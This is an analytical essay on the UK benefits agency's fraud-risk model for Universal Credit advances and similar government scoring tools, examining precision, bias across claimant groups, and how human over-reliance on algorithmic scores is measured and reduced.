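The department doesn't show the employee the score or tell her that the model made the referral. It also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated as low-risk. Like the Dutch official, she doesn't know why she is looking at a case, but she has much less reason to assume that something is wrong with it. This works less well if the low-risk cases are rare, because she will soon guess that a referral usually means high risk.

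Flagged claimants usually don't wait long. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the median delay was one day for requests that the model flagged and an employee approved, and zero for requests that no fraud control had flagged. Other fraud controls also caused a median delay of one day.

That delay is very small compared with what Dutch families went through, but it is a median, so nearly half of these claimants could have waited several days or more. The figure also leaves out genuine claimants whom an employee wrongly refused and people who gave up when asked for more evidence. A refused claimant can apply again, and the refusal doesn't automatically end the main Universal Credit claim.

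### What "three times more effective" means

The department says the model is about three times as effective as random selection. Employees refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as randomly sampled ones, and the department counts every refusal as fraud.

The department says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" in this sample. But if half the sample were high-risk, the ratio couldn't be more than 2, because the sample's refusal rate would be at least half that of the flagged requests. So the department presumably weighted the sample or took the same fraction of each group. The rest of this calculation assumes that the sample represents all requests.

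The ratio of 2.9 is a comparison and doesn't reveal the model's precision. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, 2.9% of flagged ones are, and the other 97.1% come from genuine claimants. The share of fraud that the model catches also depends on how many requests it flags:

recall = 2.9 × share of requests flagged

The department doesn't publish the share it flags, but other figures narrow the range. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that employees refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or about 2,300 a year. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch puts the number of people scored at around a million a year. Together, these give the following possibilities:

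| Share flagged | Flags per year | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 23% | 3% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 8% | 9% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2% | 29% |

The first row is probably close to the best possible precision. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between zero and £60 million, out of £800 million paid. The upper figure is 7.5% of the money, and 2.9 times that is about 22%. This is rough, because it treats a share of money as a share of requests and only covers advances that were paid. Still, it suggests that at least three-quarters of flags fall on genuine requests. In the most precise case, the model would also miss nearly all of the fraud.

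The ratio of 2.9 is evidence that employees do check the requests. They don't know which requests are control cases, so if they were refusing requests without really looking, they would refuse both groups equally often and the ratio would be 1. They must be finding something that distinguishes the flagged requests. This is better evidence than a high rate of agreement with a visible score would be, although employees may partly be using the same clues as the model.

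The department told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, but didn't say whether this covered the cost of building and running the model. By comparison, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts the department's total overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25 alone. Fraud on advances has fallen a lot since the scheme's first 18 months online, when there were a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims worth £98 million to £147 million. But the department attributes considerably more of the savings to its other controls than to the model.

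### Groups flagged more often

The fairness assessment compares groups of claimants in two ways: how often the model flagged them, and how often an employee then refused the advance. The second comparison is a ratio of precisions. Multiplying the two ratios gives the last column, which shows how many refusals the model led to per request scored:

| Group | Compared with | Flag rate | Precision | Refusals per request |
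|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

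(People aged 66 and over made only 0.1% of the requests, so their figures are unreliable.)

The model flagged claimants aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35–44, but its flags on the older group were much less likely to be right. If 20% of flags were right for the younger group, about 12% were right for the older one. A genuine claimant aged 55–65 was therefore about three times as likely to face a check. The department acknowledges that the model isn't working as well as it should for older claimants and has promised to retrain it.

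The department's conclusions group non-UK nationals with older claimants, but the two cases differ. Its figures show that flags on non-UK nationals were about as precise as flags on UK nationals, since the difference between 0.97 and 1 wasn't statistically significant. However, most flags were wrong in both groups, and non-UK nationals got 2.27 times as many, so genuine claimants among them were also more than twice as likely to be checked.

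The department considers the results for couples "good" because the model flagged them less often than single claimants and employees also refused them less often. But a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single claimant. That gap is wider than the one for claimants aged 55–65, which the department treats as a problem. When the department compares groups, it checks only whether the ratio of their flag rates and the ratio of their refusal rates are on the same side of 1, not how far apart the two ratios are.

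All of these precision figures depend on employees' decisions. If employees are stricter with foreign claimants, the flags on those claimants will look more accurate than they are. Hiding the score doesn't prevent this, because an employee can presumably still see a claimant's nationality.

The department didn't test for differences by race or sex. It uses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants provide them, and too few of the flagged claimants did.

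### The argument over human decisions

The department's main defence is that "real people always make the final call". This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a computer will refuse somebody an advance, but a weaker one to complaints about who gets checked, because a flag from the model is enough to get a request checked. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* notes that the groups flagged too often were more likely to have to find and provide additional evidence. By the time an employee approves the advance, the claimant has already done that work and waited longer for the money.

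Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. She also objected to how the department withholds details from its transparency record. Someone whose freedom of information request is refused can complain and have the refusal reviewed, but there is no such route for details withheld from transparency records, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

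Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* goes further and calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. The group says that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Its demand is easier to defend for the advances model than it would be for a tool that saved hundreds of millions of pounds, since a pause would cost the public less than £2 million a year in direct savings. (Fraudsters might also notice the pause, which would raise the cost.)

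In evidence to MPs, Amnesty International said that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination by race or gender. In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), Amnesty argues that risk profiling targets people because of statistics about groups rather than anything they have done. It says that having a human make the decision is not a sufficient safeguard, and calls on states to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration.

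A ban's effect on genuine claimants would depend on what replaced the model. To catch the same number of frauds with random checks, the department would have to check 2.9 times as many people. If it returned to appointments for everyone, all genuine claimants would face a check. Amnesty's case is strongest if the department would do fewer checks, or if it could act on specific evidence such as two claims that use the same bank account. Amnesty's objection to group statistics also applies, at least in part, to almost every classifier that scores people, so accepting it in full would rule out much more than this model.

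Another public body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), looked into the treatment of foreign nationals. It oversees the rights of EU and some other European citizens in the UK after Brexit. In August, the IMA announced in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it would take no further action. It was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model, because the department had shared classified information with it during discussions that included a site visit.

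Leaving nationality out doesn't prevent a model from flagging foreigners more often, because other facts about a claim, such as a short work history in the country, can stand in for it. Despite the model's ratio of 2.27, the IMA concluded that the Europeans it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage. It may be right, for instance if the model flags them less than other foreign nationals or if the IMA doesn't consider a one-day delay a disadvantage. But the public can't check, because the supporting evidence is classified.

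### Stopping payments before checking

The median delay for advances is short because an employee reviews the request before the department refuses it. An agency that stops payments before anyone reviews the case can do far more harm, even if its flags are more accurate.

In 2024, the UK tax authority, HMRC, ran a pilot that matched Child Benefit records against airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. It began the first rollout in August 2025. The flags came from a data match rather than a classifier's score, but HMRC still had to decide what to do with them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October, more than 8,000 of whom were genuine.

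The precision was therefore at most about 66%, roughly three times the highest plausible precision of the advances model. Yet HMRC suspended people's payments without warning, and they then had to prove that they were entitled to them. During the pilot, HMRC first checked payroll records, which can show that somebody is still working in the UK. It dropped this check for the rollout, and the number of genuine claimants with suspended payments rose sharply. HMRC later restored the check, and since March 2026 it has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

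HMRC calculated that the first rollout saved £60 million, far more than the advances model has. That is a good reason to keep using the travel data, but it doesn't justify the order in which HMRC acted. HMRC would probably have made most of the same savings if it had first run a payroll check, which takes a computer a few seconds. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each.

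California did something similar on a much larger scale with a vendor's score. At the end of 2020, after a wave of pandemic fraud, the state's unemployment agency stopped paying about 1.1 million claims that software from Thomson Reuters had flagged as suspicious. The agency did not check the claims first, so people who had lost their jobs went without income while they verified their identity. California's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate, so at most about 45% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. The true share could have been lower, since some genuine claimants may have given up or failed to produce the right documents.

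In 2023, Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check on live welfare applications. The model used 15 characteristics, not including nationality or gender, and was designed to show how much each one added to a score. A flag led to an investigation but did not decide the application. In early tests, the model had wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the model then wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often during the live trial. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

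Amsterdam's explanations could show why a score was high, but they didn't make the score more accurate. The city learned this in a limited trial in which people still investigated each flag, which was a much less harmful way to find out than California's.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now extending its use of flags to people who already receive benefits. In October 2026, it began requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant has too much in savings or has been abroad too long. The DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* says a flag doesn't indicate fraud or wrongdoing.

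The department is also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for a full review, in which claimants have to provide documents. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of these reviews identify a payment error. Big Brother Watch expects more than two million people to face a review by the end of the decade, so at the present rate about 1.6 million would go through a review that finds no error. A model that doubled that rate to 42% could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. Claimants would benefit only if the department did fewer reviews, instead of doing the same number and finding more errors.

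## How over-reliance on scores is measured

The Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's score from employees, so they can't copy it. Most organisations show the score, which makes it hard to tell whether investigators are checking cases or following the score.

Suppose a fraud manager finds that an analyst's decisions match the model's label 86% of the time. The two would often agree even if the analyst never saw the label, so the match rate alone doesn't show copying. If each is right in 80% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time without the analyst seeing the label. They will agree more if the same cases are hard for both.

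In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) object to studies that treat agreement with a system as reliance on it. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't solve the problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

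### Deciding before and after the advice

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by recording what people think before they see the advice. A participant judges a case, sees the model's label, and then judges the case again. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used this design.

If participants don't make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can only compare groups. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) predict strangers' incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. Some workers saw a model's prediction and others didn't. The predictions improved accuracy on the income task but not on the reoffending task. When a worker agreed with a wrong prediction, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had changed her mind. Researchers can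 still use a control group to measure the average effect of wrong advice, as in Bono's phishing trial.

Recording the first decision allows researchers to calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice adopted / cases where the first decision was right and the advice was wrong

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice was right

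Many papers report one minus each of these rates, so higher values are better. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), in which people judge whether reviews are genuine or deceptive, calls these measures relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance.

Here is how the manager's analyst might have reached 86% agreement over 100 payments:

| First decision | Model's label | Final decision | Payments |
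|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

The analyst's first decision matched the model's label on 70 payments. She switched to the label on another 16, which corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 4. Her over-reliance rate is 40%, because she switched on 4 of the 10 payments where she was right at first and the label was wrong. Her under-reliance rate is also 40%, because she kept her first decision on 8 of the 20 payments where she was wrong and the label was right. Seeing the label raised her accuracy from 70% to 78%.

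The same analyst would get very different figures under an older method, which counts every wrong final decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 experiments used this method. By this measure she over-relied on 14 of the 20 wrong labels, or 70%, although she had made ten of those mistakes before she saw the label. Her under-reliance rate would be only 8 out of 80, or 10%, because the 80 include all the payments on which she and the model were both right from the start.

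The two-decision design needs many cases. Only 10 of the 100 payments contribute to the over-reliance rate, and a result of 4 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from 12% to 74%. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the manager would need around 1,000 payments.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the score may also make them look more independent than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before they have formed a view. The merchant's analysts in the earlier experiments saw the score and the payment data together, so this kind of test will probably underestimate their over-reliance.

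A score can also influence an estimate without reversing a decision. If people give their answers as numbers, researchers can measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An analyst who first puts the chance of fraud at 30%, sees a score of 70% and settles on 50% has moved 20 of the 40 points towards the score, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study of family doctors who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. The measure doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake.

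### When the model is the better judge

The analyst would have done slightly better by following the model every time, since the model alone was right on 80 payments and she was right on 78. Her over-reliance rate of 40% therefore doesn't show that she should follow the model less.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as how often a person goes with the model when the two disagree. It compares this rate with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies if she follows the model more often than the rational decision-maker would, and under-relies if she follows it less often.

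The analyst and the model initially disagreed on 30 payments, and she followed the model on 16, or 53%. If the files contained enough evidence to settle every disagreement, a rational analyst would have followed the model only on the 20 payments where it was right, or 67%, and made 90 correct decisions in total. By this definition the analyst under-relies on the model, even though she also accepted four of its wrong labels.

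Guo and colleagues' method also separates two causes of her mistakes. If she had still followed the model 16 times, but only when it was right, she would have made 86 correct decisions. She made 78, and the best possible was 90. Of the 12 she missed, she lost 4 by following the model too rarely and 8 by following it on the wrong payments. Urging her to trust the model more or to trust it less would do little about those 8.

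People with a model's help often do worse than the model alone, which suggests that they under-rely on it. But in several studies, most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which researchers had called over-reliance. Both can happen if people are bad at telling when the model is wrong.

The difficulty is working out what a rational person could have concluded from the evidence. This is simple in an invented example but much harder with real payments, where the file may be inconclusive. A manager who mainly worries about analysts abandoning correct decisions can use the simpler over-reliance rate. To decide whether analysts should follow the model more often, she needs something closer to Guo and colleagues' comparison, preferably weighted by the cost of each mistake.

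### False flags and missing flags

Psychologists divide over-reliance into errors of *commission* and errors of *omission*. An investigator makes an error of commission if she acts on a false flag despite evidence against it, for example by refusing an honest claimant. She makes an error of omission if she misses a fraud because the software didn't flag it.

Researchers rarely study errors of omission in fraud work, partly because most unflagged cases never reach a person. The large online merchant's software approves most payments automatically. If one of those is fraudulent, the error comes from the threshold, not from an analyst's reliance on the score. An investigator can make an error of omission only if she had a chance to look, for example when she skims the rest of a customer's account because only one payment was flagged.

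Researchers also struggle to find enough missed frauds for a study, for the same reason that recall is hard to measure. The two-decision design doesn't help much, because participants have no advice to react to when the software flags nothing.

A better test would be to give two groups of investigators the same files, including some known frauds, and tell only one group that the software had found nothing. Bono's phishing trial used a similar design, but its software gave an explicit verdict of "harmless", which is probably more persuasive than the absence of a flag.

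### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

One of the few studies of both kinds of error in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, without reasons. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen also labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

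A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. The fault created a rare natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors themselves.

The workers did use the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't follow it blindly:

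- Workers investigated 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory. Among those that should not have had the label, they investigated 57%.
- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest.
- Among cases that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

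The workers seem to have avoided errors of omission very well. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This makes it unlikely that the workers were just investigating more cases at random.

The evidence on commission is weaker. Workers investigated 57% of the false "mandatory" cases, only nine percentage points less than the rate for mandatory cases in general. But they investigated about 45% of all cases, so they would have investigated some of the falsely labeled ones anyway, and nobody recorded what they thought before seeing the score. The recalculated score is also just the one the model should have displayed, and the model can be wrong about a family even when the software works.

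These mistakes may have been unusually easy to catch. In many cases the fault made the software treat parts of a family's history as blank, while the workers could still see the correct records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both facts helped them catch the mistakes, and aren't sure whether explanations would have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from opening the records. If a fraud model has learned a misleading pattern from accurate data, its data matches the records, so the analyst has no such mismatch to notice.

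### Public-sector decisions, police officers and army cadets

Survey experiments on public-sector decisions have tested the narrower question of whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

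People could pass this test and still follow bad advice too often, as long as they did so equally for both sources. The result about minorities is more worrying for benefit fraud investigations, because an investigator could have a low over-reliance rate on average but a high one for foreign claimants. An agency therefore needs to calculate the rate separately for each group.

*‘Just like I thought’* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. In such a group, high agreement with the system mostly reflects what the officers already believed, and a good recommendation may fail to correct an officer who is wrong.

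*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the two-decision design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their answer. The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough evidence for participants to recognize wrong advice.

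Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of all these trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. These rates still include people whose first answer was already wrong. Excluding them would raise the over-reliance rates to roughly 10% for cadets and 35% for the public, if participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77% and 52%).

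This large gap may not be due to military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task. The public's 52% accuracy was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from a system that the survey sometimes described as extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This probably overstates under-reliance by a lot. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so the figure implies that participants rejected about 90% of it. The study counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, so people who were right from the start and kept their answer apparently count as having rejected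 advice that agreed with them.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission. It may also understate how often people make errors of commission with more accurate tools. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A fraud model that is right 95% of the time gives analysts much less practice at catching its mistakes than one that is wrong half the time.

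### How large the effect is

Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Of the studies that found it, five used crowd workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, two gave experts a task unlike their own work, and three tested experts on their real tasks and found much weaker effects. (These add up to ten, and the list of nine cites one study twice, so the count of nine is approximate.) All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

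This pattern suggests that much of the over-reliance in experiments comes from people who have little reason to care about the answer. It isn't conclusive, because many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present. A count of studies also doesn't measure the size of the effect, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

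Medical studies provide some of the best figures on over-reliance among professionals. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned correct first judgements after wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6–11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the mistakes larger. Some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, so the AI may not be responsible for the full 7%.

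Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%. This figure and the 7% rate measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Depending on the method, the analyst with 100 payments over-relied on 4% of all cases, 20% or 70% of wrong labels, or 40% of the wrong labels that contradicted a correct first decision. Differences like these could explain much of the disagreement over how large over-reliance is.

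### Applying the results to fraud and bot detection

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people and seven used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. Results from crowd workers are a poor guide to how professional investigators behave. The experiments are probably more relevant to people who casually look up an account on a bot detector, because they also have little training and little to lose.

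The medical results are closer to fraud work because the participants were professionals doing something like their normal jobs. But a pathologist can look again at the cells in an image, while a payment file may contain nothing that proves fraud or rules it out. Fraud analysts may therefore follow wrong scores more than 7% of the time. Some of those mistakes wouldn't be over-reliance, because no available evidence would have exposed them. A call to the customer might have exposed them, though, so a study also has to decide whether evidence the analyst could have gathered but didn't counts as available.

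The two rates hardly apply to bulk bot counts. A researcher who automatically removes every account that scores above a threshold makes no individual decisions, so she accepts all of the detector's false positives.

The two experiments with fraud analysts can't provide either rate, because the analysts didn't judge the same payment before and after seeing its score. A merchant could have an analyst do this for 1,000 old payments whose outcomes it knows. Analysts spent about 44 seconds on a payment without a score, so the first decisions would take one analyst about 12 hours. The second decisions would probably take less time.

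## What reduces over-reliance

A merchant whose analysts follow too many wrong scores can change when they see the score, what they see in its place, or what they have to do before acting on it. Some organisations already use these remedies, but most of the trials involved volunteers or simulated analysts:

| Remedy | Evidence from working professionals | Evidence from volunteers or simulations |
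|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the score | None known in fraud work | Better first judgements, mixed effects on final decisions |
| Hiding the score | Fraud analysts wrongly blocked more customers without it | A test on language models |
| Mixing in random cases | A benefits agency does it but reports no test | None known |
| Showing how often similar scores were right | None known | No clean comparison |
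| Requiring a corroborating check | A tax agency dropped one, and wrongful suspensions rose | None known |
| Reasons written by language models | A phishing trial that can't separate the reason from the verdict | Several trials, mostly discouraging |
| Learning to defer | None known | Tests with synthetic analysts |

### Deciding before seeing the score

Researchers measure over-reliance by asking people to decide before they see the advice, and this step may also reduce it. Psychologists call it a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts the habit of accepting a ready-made answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca et al. (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

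*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing designs also made people follow the AI's correct predictions less often. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

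Having people decide before they see the AI's assessment can also improve their first decision without improving their final one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 volunteers judge defendants from witness statements. One group judged each case, then saw an AI's assessment and could confirm or change their answer. The other group saw the assessment first. In the third case, the AI's assessment was wrong and contradicted the statements. Of the people who hadn't yet seen it, 66% judged the case correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. But after the first group saw the assessment, only 43% gave the right final answer, which wasn't significantly different from the other group's 34%. A second experiment with 260 people and more cases also found no benefit for final decisions.

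Few people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong verdict. Of the 74 who decided first, 32 ended with the right answer, 10 agreed with the AI, and the other 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. So the wrong advice mostly made people unsure. In fraud work, that may do less damage than a wrong verdict, because an unsure analyst can escalate the payment.

Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the AI. The analyst in the previous section's example disagreed with the model on 30 of 100 payments. If a senior analyst settled all 30 correctly, correct decisions would rise from 78 to 90. The 30 checks would cost $180 at the $6 each assumed earlier. Avoiding 12 mistakes would save at least $960 on $100 purchases but possibly only $192 on $20 purchases, so the merchant might send the senior analyst only the disagreements over larger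 purchases.

Having analysts decide before they see the score adds little time, since seeing it saved the merchant's analysts only about six seconds of work per payment.

### Hiding the score

The Department for Work and Pensions lists hiding risk ratings from employees as one of its safeguards for claimants, but its transparency record includes no comparison between employees who see the ratings and those who don't.

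Hiding the score deprives reviewers of any useful information it contains. In the 2022 experiment, fraud analysts who worked without the score wrongly blocked more customers and caught about the same share of fraud. A merchant that hid its scores permanently should therefore expect more wrongful blocks. Hiding the score makes more sense when the reviewers' verdicts will later be used as labels, because seeing the score would bias those verdicts.

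For a reviewer's judgment to be independent of the score, the person who assembles the file must not see the score either. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits an experimental system that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. One language model gathers evidence about a transaction and another judges it. Hiding the score from the judge didn't make it independent, because the first model had seen the score while gathering the evidence. The same could happen if a junior investigator who knows the score prepares a file for a senior one who doesn't.

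### Mixing random cases into the queue

The Department for Work and Pensions also mixes random cases into the queue, so that a referral alone implies less. How much less depends on the mix. Suppose a benefits office can review 100 requests a day, 20% of flagged requests are fraudulent, and 2% of all requests are:

| Flagged requests | Random requests | Frauds in the queue | Chance that a given request is fraudulent |
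|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 16.4 | 16% |
| 50 | 50 | 11 | 11% |
| 10 | 90 | 3.8 | 4% |

A request's selection is weak evidence of fraud only in the last row, where the queue contains less than a fifth of the fraud it could have held. With 20 random requests a day, an employee who knows the mix should still give a referral a 16% chance of being fraudulent.

A small random share is more useful for testing the employees. Over 50 working days, they would review 1,000 random requests, of which about 20 would be fraudulent. If they refused 60, at least 40 of the refusals would be mistakes, or about 4% of the 980 genuine requests. Since employees don't know which requests are random, they probably make this mistake at least as often with genuine requests that the model flagged. That would be around 130 wrongly refused people in 50 days, whom the office would otherwise count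 as fraudsters it had caught. (The office needs a reliable figure for the 2%, which it could get by investigating the random requests thoroughly.)

The mix means the office loses the chance to catch 3.6 frauds a day. It also puts about 20 honest claimants a day through a check, which is a small burden if the check takes an hour but a large one if it delays their money for weeks.

### Showing how often similar scores were right

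A merchant could replace "560 out of 1,000" with "about 15 of every 100 past payments in this range were fraudulent". The analyst would then start from a measured frequency and be less likely to mistake 560 for a 56% chance of fraud.

Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Only 18% of those it rates as high-risk reoffend, but officials don't see this figure when they use the system, and they disagree with its ratings just 3.2% of the time. They might disagree more often if they saw the 18%. However, the 3.2% appears to cover all ratings. If most prisoners get a low rating that is usually right, officials could have good reasons to agree nearly every time.

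The experiments don't show whether knowing how often a program is right reduces over-reliance on it. In one that Agudo and colleagues cite, people learned that a program was right 68% of the time and seldom changed their predictions to match it. But they had made their own predictions first, which could explain the result just as well. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts knew how often the software's "not malicious" verdicts were right but still missed many threats when such a verdict was wrong.

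The merchant needs enough known outcomes to calculate the figure. If a score range contains 200 past payments and 30 were frauds, the estimate is 15%, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The figure goes out of date, and if the software normally blocks payments in a score range, the merchant has to let a random sample through to measure it. I think it is still worth doing because it estimates the probability of fraud, which analysts often mistake the raw score for.

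Letting analysts adjust the tool is a riskier way to help them understand it. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) cites a study in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system followed it more, whether or not its recommendations were accurate.

### Requiring a corroborating check before a sanction

Under this rule, an investigator can't block a payment or refuse a claim until at least one other check supports the decision. The closest thing to a field test is HMRC's Child Benefit programme, where wrongful suspensions rose sharply after the agency dropped its payroll check. HMRC expanded the programme at the same time, so this wasn't a controlled trial.

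The rule looks cheap for the large online merchant. With the score visible, its analysts in 2022 would reject about 18 of every 100 payments in the review band, and about 10 of those would be genuine. Checking all 18 at $6 each would cost $108. If the payments were $100 each, the 10 wrongful blocks would cost $800, so the checks would save more than they cost even if they caught only two of these mistakes.

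The rule doesn't help when a fraud gets a low score, because analysts can approve a payment without a check. It may even lead busy analysts to approve more frauds, since approving lets them avoid a phone call. The merchant could reduce this temptation by requiring the same check on a random sample of approvals.

Reducing over-reliance also requires defining what counts as a check. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes alerts that include "corroboration indicators" from two other detectors. Those detectors presumably read the same transaction records as the main model, so a call to the customer would be better corroboration.

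### Reasons that an investigator can check

The Rwandan design also shows the difference between a list of influential inputs and a reason an investigator can check. Each alert lists the three inputs that contributed most to the score, according to SHAP. It also shows how far the account has departed from its own behaviour over the previous 30 days.

Suppose an alert lists the number of incoming transfers as the factor that raised an account's score the most. The analyst then knows what the model used, but not whether the number is unusual for this customer. If the alert also shows that the account normally receives two transfers a week and received 40 yesterday, she can check those figures against the account's history and look for an innocent explanation, such as a collection for a funeral. The comparison doesn't prove fraud, but it gives her a specific fact to investigate.

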